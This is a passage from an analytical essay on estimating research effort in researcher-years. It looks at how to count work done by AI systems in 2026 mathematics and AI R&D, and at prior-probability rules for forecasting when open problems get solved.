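| Researchers who start together | Every path takes 30 years | Exponential path lengths | Ten years plus a random time |
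|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 20 | 30 years | 1.5 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 10.2 years |

Under the compromise, going from one researcher to four halves the wait, while going from 20 to 100 saves less than a year. The shape of the distribution also affects the total recorded effort. By the time one of 100 researchers succeeds, they have together spent 3,000 researcher-years in the first case, 30 in the second and 1,020 in the compromise. A large historical total may therefore mean only that many people were searching at once.

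Other readers replied that trying many directions is more valuable because most of them probably lead nowhere. Later researchers can also learn from failed attempts which approaches haven't worked. But one commenter thought that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, because the first generation of students mostly elaborates on the founders' ideas. By that estimate, alignment research still had at least 25 years to go.

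In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares considers a problem that is only partly serial. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if that somehow completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Alignment would then look 90% finished when measured in person-years, but the rest would still take 25 years and only 24 would remain.

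The figures of 100 person-years and 25 years in Soares's example are illustrations, not estimates. Soares uses the example to criticise people who defend research that makes AI more capable by saying it helps alignment even more. Studies of how current models behave can run in parallel, because many people can make observations at once. Theoretical work may be much more serial, and in the worst case needs a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory.

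Readers objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers work in parallel and often work much faster in wartime. One reply was that large numbers of engineers can help only after somebody has worked out what to build, as Apollo's planners had. Another objection was that alignment may never need a complete theory, because developers might manage with rough methods that work for present systems and then use those systems to help align the next ones. Counting researcher-years can't settle this disagreement, which is mostly about whether alignment is already an engineering problem.

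Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already doing the work have to train the newcomers, and a larger team needs more coordination. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, so a team of 40 has 780 pairs, about 17 times as many as the 45 in a team of ten.

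The time people spend keeping up with colleagues can cancel out the benefit of hiring. If each person spends 1% of their time keeping up with each colleague, ten people do the work of 9.1 undisturbed people, 50 do the work of 25.5, and 100 do the work of only one, because they spend nearly all their time keeping up with each other. Organisations avoid this by dividing into groups that seldom need to talk to each other, which is possible only if the work can be divided too.

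Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies to a single project that is already behind schedule. A project with years to spare has time to train new people. The law also doesn't apply to the researchers Soares describes, who barely coordinate and so lose little time to meetings. Each of them must work through a long sequence of steps, and that difficulty remains even if communication takes no time, unless faster workers such as AI systems can shorten the steps.

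Long chains of steps that must be done in order are another reason to record the longest sustained efforts alongside a problem's total researcher-years. Adding several hundred people in 1986 would have greatly raised the total for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would not have brought Wiles's proof forward nearly as much.

### Uneven talent

Some researchers write far more papers than others. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 people with a single paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. If this rule held exactly, 61% of authors would publish only once. In the zbMATH Open index of mathematics the share is about 44%, but the pattern is similar.

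Price's law describes the same inequality. It holds that half of the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of authors, so in a field of 10,000 authors, 100 write half the papers. Derek de Solla Price was writing about scientific publications, but people often quote his law as a rule that the square root of a company's staff does half the work.

Lotka's law and Price's law agree only if the most prolific author has an oddly large number of papers. If 10,000 authors follow Lotka's law exactly and the most prolific has about 6,000 papers, then roughly 100 authors write half of the total, which matches Price's law. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, it takes about 750 authors to write half. Lotka's law is therefore compatible with much less concentration than Price's.

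Neither law implies that a larger field is less productive per person. Suppose a field grows from 100 authors to 10,000 and its output grows in proportion. Under Price's law, the group that writes half the papers grows only from 10 people to 100, so each of them must write ten times as many papers as before. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the law cannot hold at every size. Price separately claimed that the number of outstanding scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists. If so, getting five times as many outstanding scientists would take 25 times as many scientists overall.

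Price's claim about quality would make sense if the most able people became researchers first. Suppose the share of people whose ability exceeds some level x falls as 1/x², and a growing field always recruits the best people who remain. The field's total ability then grows as the square root of its headcount. With 100 times as many researchers, it has only 10 times as much ability, the same result as λ = 0.5, even though nobody has duplicated any work.

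Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, combined American earnings data with a growth model in which workers choose whether to go into research, and concluded that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. They therefore regard a good part of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured as temporary. That part should end when research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, unlike a decline caused by a shortage of easy ideas.

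Fields never recruit people strictly in order of ability, though. When Riemann posed his hypothesis, hardly any university admitted women, and for a long time afterwards few people in poor countries could become mathematicians. Some of the later growth came from letting in talented people who would previously have done something else. China, for example, accounts for much of the recent increase in doctorates, and there is no reason to think its new mathematicians were less able than existing mathematicians elsewhere. A forecaster who assumed that quality-adjusted effort grew as the square root of headcount would probably overcorrect.

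Another danger is correcting for the same effect twice. Taking the square root of a hundredfold increase in researchers once for duplication and again for talent reduces it to a factor of 3.2. But if λ was estimated by comparing output with headcount, it already includes the effect of less able newcomers, and a second correction would count that effect again.

### What proof times since 1960 suggest

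*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the growth of knowledge with the growth in the number of papers, using 213 million publications. It measures knowledge by how much structure the citations between them contain. The number of publications grew exponentially, but this measure grew linearly.

That result is less informative than it looks. The measure is a difference between two entropies, and under Kang and colleagues' formula, it can't much exceed the logarithm of the number of citations. When the number of citations grows exponentially, its logarithm grows only linearly, so the measure could not have grown exponentially for long, regardless of what scientists discovered.

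Kang and colleagues also collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, which provide a better test. If twice the researchers meant twice the progress, the time from conjecture to proof should have become shorter. They averaged the times for each year with a proof and found no significant trend across the 32 annual averages.

A constant wait for solutions suggests that success per researcher-year has fallen, because the number of mathematicians per conjecture has grown by roughly 2.3% a year, or fourfold over 60 years. If each open conjecture gets four times as much work but is no more likely to be solved in a given year, each researcher-year is a quarter as likely to succeed as before.

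Mathematicians proved ten of the listed conjectures in each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, while the number of publishing mathematicians doubled from 97,000 to 192,000, so proofs per mathematician halved. They proved 19 in the 2000s but no more than ten in the 2010s. With numbers this small, the trend depends a good deal on which decades are compared and on which conjectures Wikipedia's editors and the experts consulted by Kang and colleagues happened to remember.

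The lack of a trend in waiting times is weak evidence on its own, because the test could easily miss a real improvement. Suppose the chance of proving an open conjecture was 1% a year in 1960 and has risen fourfold since, while the number of new conjectures has grown by 2% a year. The average wait among newly proved conjectures would have fallen only from about 45 years to 30. A drop of that size is hard to detect in a list where individual waits range from two years to 387.

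The waits on the list got longer. The median wait was about 22 years for the 30 conjectures proved by 1996 and about 40 years for those proved since 1998. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, according to a standard rank test. This is weak evidence against a large gain in speed.

A more serious problem is that Kang and colleagues listed only conjectures that had been proved. They left out open conjectures and disproved ones, even though the wait for a disproof is just as easy to measure. Their list includes six conjectures from 1970, which were proved in 1983, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2012 and 2018, but none from that year that are still open. Mathematicians tend to settle easier problems first, so those left for later decades are harder on average. The waits could therefore stay the same, or even lengthen, while mathematicians became much better at proving things.

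How this affects a forecast depends on whether the forecast covers a whole field or a single problem. If mathematicians have already solved the easier conjectures, the average researcher-year in the field now settles fewer of them. But solving one conjecture doesn't make related ones harder, and it may make them easier if the proof supplies new methods, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. Applying the field's falling success rate to one old problem could therefore understate the value of the latest researcher-years spent on it.

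## Counting research done by AI systems

The totals so far count only people. That was adequate while people did nearly all the research, but in mathematics it stopped being so during 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often paper titles and abstracts mention them. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians solved problems in the top 300 at a rate of about 1% a year. In about six months after May 2026, 95 of the 300 were solved, more than 25 years' worth of normal progress, and AI systems did much of the work. The number of mathematicians hardly changed in those months, so a headcount would show only half a year of ordinary research.

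A total that includes AI work needs an exchange rate between machines and people. There are four main candidates:

- running time, which counts an hour of an AI agent's work as an hour of a person's (an agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as search engines and programs);
- human time, or how long a person would have needed for the same task;
- cost, which divides the bill for computing by what a researcher costs per year;
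- measured speed-up, which starts from how much faster a research group progresses with AI and asks how many extra people would have had the same effect.

### Ten working years in 21 hours

Running time is the easiest measure to calculate. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years of 2,000 hours each.

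The true figure could be far lower. Agents that run on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so 950 of them probably repeat each other's work more than 950 biologists would. They also spend time waiting for searches to finish, and an ordinary program could do some of their other work. If only one agent-hour in a hundred replaced an hour of a biologist's work, the whole search replaced five weeks of a biologist's work.

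The estimate could also be far higher, because language models read and write much faster than people. If an agent does ten hours of a biologist's reading in one hour, the search counts as a hundred researcher-years. The two assumptions give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and we can't tell from the run's log which is closer.

The ten years also leave out the time people spent. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. Any time people spent guiding the search belongs in the total, and the Copenhagen team's hours would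 help check how much human work such a discovery takes.

The running time for the same task can also change. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, describes how Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in code so that a computer can check every step. In early September, the agents took 11 days and produced some 13 million lines. By 9 November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Unless the company used many more agents the second time, the same work took about a ninth as many agent-hours after two months.

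### What a solution costs

Measuring AI research by cost or by human time requires data that AI companies rarely publish. Epoch AI noted in August that the most impressive results had come from these companies, which had disclosed little about the experiments behind them. Binder found enough clues to estimate the computing used for nine solutions and for OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In an earlier analysis, Binder found that when AI can do a task at all, it typically uses about 3 × 10¹² arithmetic operations for each second a person would need.

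The first two rows of the table are Binder's estimates, which he calls highly uncertain. The other two rows follow from them, given a working year of 2,000 hours and an assumed cost of $200,000 per researcher-year.

| | Average of nine problems | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, in arithmetic operations | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| Cost of computing | $110 | $2.7 million |
| Researcher-years, by cost | 0.0006 (about an hour) | 14 |
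| Researcher-years, by human time | 1.3 | 30,000 |

The two conversions differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Human time looks more sensible for the nine ordinary problems, since hardly anyone would say that an hour was enough. Binder suggests one paper's worth of work as a rough lower bound for what a person would have needed, and puts that at 0.37 years of full-time research.

The estimate of 30,000 researcher-years for Navier–Stokes matches the highest estimate for two centuries of work on steam-engine safety. It is probably much too high, because the exchange rate comes from tasks that AI does well, and much of the computing on a problem this hard presumably went into dead ends. The cost-based estimate of 14 researcher-years correctly measures what else the money could have bought, but it is no better as a measure of effort, because 14 mathematicians working for a year would almost certainly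 not have solved the problem. Computing also gets cheaper, so a cost-based total would give the same work less weight each year.

Measuring AI work in human time has a different weakness for open problems, because nobody knows how long people would have needed to solve them. An estimator has to guess from how hard the problem seems, but the effort total was supposed to be independent evidence of how hard it is. If someone credits an AI proof with 5,000 researcher-years because the problem looked that hard, that figure adds no evidence about the problem's difficulty.

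Converting AI work into researcher-years works better for tasks that evaluators have timed people doing, but those tasks are becoming less useful for the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Published costs usually leave out failed attempts. In August, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science and said the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000 in total, The Algorithmic Bridge reported. All ten problems had been open for at least ten years, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. If OpenAI's model had also tried 90 others and failed, the cost per solution would be about ten times higher. The human totals for Fermat's Last Theorem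 and P versus NP consist mostly of failed attempts, so a fair comparison has to include the model's failures. Epoch AI makes such a comparison possible for its benchmark by publishing the list of problems and the default budget of $300 for each.

### Faster research groups

A measured speed-up already accounts for wasted and duplicated work, because it reflects only the progress made. The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between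 March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

To convert this into a number of researchers, let S be the speed-up due to AI and λ the exponent for duplicated work from the research production function. A group would need S^(1/λ) times as many researchers to progress S times as fast, so AI is equivalent to S^(1/λ) − 1 extra researchers for each existing one. Every case in the table is based on the assumption that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration.

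| Total speed-up | Speed-up due to AI | Extra researchers per person, λ = 1 | Extra researchers per person, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 | 5.8 |

In a company with 1,000 researchers, AI would therefore add between 240 and 5,800 researcher-years a year. This range is wide, but much narrower than the ranges for running time and cost. The real numbers may be higher, because progress also depends on computing power, which extra people would have to share.

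The evidence for the factor of two is fairly good but not conclusive. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

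In the public version of a document in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version. METR's evaluators think it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The difference between 1.97 and 2 may matter for a safety policy, but it hardly affects an effort total, which changes almost threefold with the choice of λ alone.

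Asking staff how much AI helps them would be simpler, but METR (2026) argued in May that Anthropic's survey of its employees provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If AI's work is converted to researcher-years by how much it speeds up progress, all that code was worth roughly zero. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the gains came after the report, or if progress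 would have slowed without AI because the easier improvements had run out. In the second case, counting by speed-up would leave out the AI work that kept research going at its old pace.

Companies record code output automatically, but using it as a substitute for research output can mislead. Readers of a post in which Thomas Kwa tried to infer Anthropic's speed-up from its code explained why. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on work AI can't speed up. If AI made coding ten times faster, they would finish 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, times as many projects in the same time. Even if coding became instant, they would finish only twice as many.

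A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. For a group of 100 programmers, that is like adding up to 180 people if the estimator counts code, or 30 if the estimator counts releases. Releases are the better measure because users don't benefit from code that is never released.

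In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models research tasks from its own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the key findings. If a person has to finish every task, an estimator should count only the time AI saves that person. Mathematics suits AI better because a computer can check the result.

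### The Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs

Outsiders can learn little about the effort behind even the most famous AI result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. If 50 people each spent a full day on it, the verification took about a fifth of a researcher-year.

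Alpöge's own time was also short by historical standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the timeline published with the proof runs 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. That is 0.11 researcher-years at normal hours, or 0.22 at twice those hours. The timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had announced, so some of the AI work behind the proof took place at a rival company. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a description of months of expert guidance, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

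The AI's share of the work is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used. The length of the proof is not a reliable measure of the work either. A person writing 50 lines of Lean a day would need about 1,400 working years to write its 17 million lines, but Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, and a person would have looked for a shorter one from the start.

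Failed attempts count too. In August, about 60 Claude subagents had spent a day and a half on an earlier request to prove the hypothesis, which adds up to roughly one working year of running time. They failed, but Anthropic describes a new result in number theory that came out of the attempt. People were also still trying to prove it. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, according to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in it. Few people had known about the draft, so large hidden efforts like Wiles's may be more common than they seemed.

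The best-documented human effort on the Yang–Mills result is the checking. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls its new manuscripts a form of raw research data that experts still have to turn into understanding. Five physicists and mathematicians took on that job. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the claim. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. Even if all five had worked full time until their statement of 25 November, they would have spent only 0.4 researcher-years.

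Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. An estimate that counts only the computing and the month of checking would leave out that work too. The Riemann proof likewise draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a mathematician Torres cites. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, this earlier work should be counted separately. The AI work should also be reported separately, in agent-hours or arithmetic operations, so that later estimators can convert it to researcher-years at a better rate.

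AI also complicates the rule of leaving out amateurs who did not know the existing methods, which made sense when they had almost no chance of success. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) recounts how a self-described "math noob" used AI to prove a conjecture that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier. The proof took a month of free time and a large number of tokens. The relevant knowledge was in the model, so the amateur's ignorance is no longer a reason to leave out the attempt.

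### Did older problems last longer?

AI did not solve problems in order of age in 2026. In May, it resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In late July, mathematicians announced a week apart that a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one were false, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In November, AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years after it was posed.

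By 9 August, an online catalogue listed 510 AI contributions to open problems, nearly half of them from the previous five weeks. It scores each problem from 0 to 100 for how much mathematicians cared about it before it was solved, with the Riemann hypothesis set at 100. The highest score among solved problems rose from 40 in May to 55 and then 65 in July. This rise may not mean that AI progressed from minor problems to major ones, because the highest score to date can never fall and tends to rise as more problems are solved.

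A list of solved problems can't show whether other problems remain unsolved because of their age or importance. Binder's ranking is a better test of the effect of importance because it includes open problems.

| Rank by mentions in papers | Solved 1975–2025 | Rate per year | Solved since May 2026 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
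| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

The most discussed problems were about as likely to be solved as the rest, before and after AI. The ten most discussed had a noticeably higher rate, but at the average rate of about 60% a year, chance alone would produce five or more solutions among ten problems about one time in five. AI companies may also have used more computing on the famous problems.

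The recorded age of an open problem can even be wrong, which can make the problem look decades harder than it was. Scientific American describes an Erdős problem that still counted as open although it had been unknowingly solved in a remark in a 1981 paper.

The historical rate of 1% a year matches the constant hazard that Hisano and Sornette estimated from a different list. At that rate, a forecaster would have expected one or two of the 300 problems to be solved in the half-year after May 2026, but 95 were. A forecast based on effort would have been just as wrong if it counted only work by people. The jump is strong evidence that the chance of a solution depends on how much work is done, including work by machines, and not on how much time passes.

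Forecasters largely failed to predict the announcement. Williams reports that superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was still 2035 just before the announcement, according to Mowshowitz, and one forecast made with Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. That is close to the 0.11% implied by the historical rate, a constant hazard of 1% a year. The rate for the second half of 2026 gives about 6% for the same period.

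## From effort already spent to a chance of success

Suppose a problem remains unsolved after 1,000 researcher-years. To estimate the chance that another 1,000 will solve it, we need a rule for what the failure so far implies. The oldest such rule counts trials. People who apply it to research usually treat each calendar year as one trial, however much work was done that year.

### Laplace's rule of succession

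Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it rose on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first sunrise every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). If an event has failed to happen in all N trials so far, the same reasoning gives the next trial a 1/(N + 2) chance of success. This equals the success rate across the N failures plus one imagined success and one imagined failure.

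*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The start of AI research is conventionally dated to 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. But by the same rule, the first AI researchers would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, so Davidson considers the 20% too high as well.

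The rule also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 48%, and with ever shorter trials it approaches 50%. They recommend using that limit. After T years without success, the chance of at least t more years without it is

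(1 + t/T)^(−1).

Setting t to T/3 gives 75%, which is the Doomsday rule that Lipton and Regan applied to conjectures. The rule corresponds to a Pareto prior on calendar time with an exponent of 1.

The choice of unit matters most for young problems. For a conjecture open for 20 years, the chance of a solution in the next year is 4.5% with yearly trials and 4.7% with monthly trials. Both versions of the rule are time-based priors, so they ignore how much work people do, which is a more serious weakness.

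### A test on 206 conjectures

*Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022) provides a dataset for testing Laplace's rule. It contains conjectures that Wikipedia listed as unsolved on 1 November 2022, with estimates of when people first posed them. The accompanying post, *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, applies the rule to the ages of 206 conjectures to simulate how many will be solved within three, five and ten years. Sempere planned to become more sceptical of the rule if the actual number fell outside the simulation's 99% interval.

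The last two columns of the table show what a constant hazard would imply, using Hisano and Sornette's 1% a year and the 0.6% a year that follows from Bergal's half-life.

| Years after November 2022 | Laplace's rule, 90% interval | Laplace's rule, 98% interval | Constant hazard of 1% | Constant hazard of 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6–16 | 4–18 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 11–24 | 9–27 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 23–40 | 20–43 | 20 | 12 |

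Laplace's rule predicts more solutions than either hazard rate because it gives young conjectures a high chance of being solved. Its middle estimate is about 11 solutions in three years, the same as if every conjecture on the list were roughly 50 years old. Three years is too short to distinguish the rule's predictions from those of a 1% hazard rate, but ten years might have been enough. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the conjectures as independent, and one new method can settle several at once.

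AI has since made the longer tests hard to interpret. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single unreleased model produced 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. If AI solved the same share of Sempere's list as of Binder's 300 problems, about 65 of the 206 have already been solved, well above the ten-year interval. That count would contradict Laplace's rule, though less strongly than it would contradict a constant hazard.

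### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt proposed a rule based on effort in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). In this model, people solve a problem once they have spent an unknown threshold of resources, D, on it, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. The model is meant for problems that people have to solve only once and whose difficulty they cannot guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture. As a rough test for this kind of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

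A person that uncertain has a wide, smooth prior on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a flat box that runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could plausibly be necessary. This prior is called log-uniform. It makes D as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the share of the box that lies below z:

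P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling the effort from z to 2z adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to the chance of success, whatever z is. Ten more researcher-years double the effort on a problem that has received ten, but add only 0.1% to the effort on one that has received 10,000. The 30% test requires the box to span at least 3.3 factors of ten, so each doubling adds at most nine percentage points.

Suppose a problem could need anything from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that before work starts, each doubling of effort within that range has a 6% chance of being the one that succeeds. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, the chance for the next doubling rises to 10%. If that fails too, the following doubling has an 11% chance. The chance keeps rising because we assumed that a million researcher-years would be enough, so each failure leaves fewer doublings in which success could come.

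The Pareto prior has no upper end. If people have already spent E₀ researcher-years without success, the chance that the problem is still open when the total reaches E is

P(D > E) = (E₀/E)^α.

After z researcher-years have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is about α/z. Each doubling of the total effort succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α), no matter how many earlier doublings failed. This probability is 50% when α is 1, 29% when α is 0.5 and 10% when α is 0.15.

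Cotton-Barratt arrives at this prior by assuming extreme ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should reach the same forecast whether they measure effort in hours or in centuries, and only a power law has that property. Fallenstein and Mennen had earlier proposed the same prior for general-purpose AI. This assumption doesn't determine α, so forecasters have to estimate it from other problems. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find the width of a box easier to guess than α.

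Both priors assume that the problem is solvable. If the probability that it is solvable is q, the chance of success must be multiplied by q, and q falls with each failure. Davidson gives an example in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. Suppose someone in 1956 gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. Because the rule makes early success likely, 64 years of failure would push the probability of impossibility above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall below 2%. Someone who gave the same 20% but started with only a 1% chance of success in the first year would be more optimistic by 2020, putting impossibility at 29% and AGI by 2036 at 6.3%.

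The assumption of a single threshold of unknown size fails when people know roughly how much work a job needs. One reader of a later post on the subject gave COVID-19 vaccines as an example. Doubling funding from $1 million to $2 million could not have vaccinated billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Cotton-Barratt considers two milder cases. If part of a job predictably takes 1,000 units, D must be above 1,000. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, D cannot be much higher than that.

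Finally, the simple update assumes that people learn nothing from their work except that it hasn't succeeded yet, but they can often see whether a solution is close. Nobody expects another $100 to produce a working fusion reactor today, although it has a small chance under both priors. Visible progress can also raise the chance of success. Quanta Magazine reports that the two teams who used AI on the Navier–Stokes problem and related questions in 2026 both relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which was very different from most mathematicians' methods. Anyone who recognised the strategy's promise had a reason for optimism that a total of researcher-years would not reflect.

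### How much tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa used the idea that each doubling of resources is equally valuable to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people often assume. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve on average. For an all-or-nothing problem, this is the chance that the doubling solves it. Kwa takes 10% as a typical value.

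A problem ten times less tractable than the typical one would need ten doublings of resources, or about 1,000 times as much, for a 10% chance of success. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than this on almost any solvable problem, such as building a Mars colony or resolving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would more or less certainly be solved by the next doubling, and important problems that easy are rare because someone has usually solved them already. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the typical tractability in either direction, a hundredfold range in all.

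The main exceptions are problems that don't fit the model. Clearing a pile of rubbish takes a fixed amount of work per tonne, so the value of doubling the effort depends on how much people have already cleared. Other problems may be impossible, or nobody may know where to begin. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them.

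One reader asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. In a sense it does, since the hundredfold range follows from logarithmic returns. Another doubted the range for problems that hardly anyone works on, because people may be avoiding them for good reason. A third imagined a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and tried every method they know. A chance below 1% for the next 100 hours seems reasonable, unless the student can learn something new in that time. Fields learn new methods, so Kwa's bound is more plausible for them than for one person with a fixed set of methods.

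A hundredfold range is still very wide for a forecast, since a doubling of effort could bring anything from a 1% chance of success to near certainty. But it rules out giving a solvable problem one chance in 10,000 per doubling just because it looks hard. Narrowing the range further requires data on past problems.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson used such data to forecast AGI. The framework keeps Laplace's constant but unknown chance per trial and replaces his optimistic starting point. It has four inputs:

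- the first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds (Laplace's is 1/2);
- the number of virtual successes, v, which determines how much each failure lowers the estimate;
- the start date, after which failures count as evidence;
- the definition of a trial.

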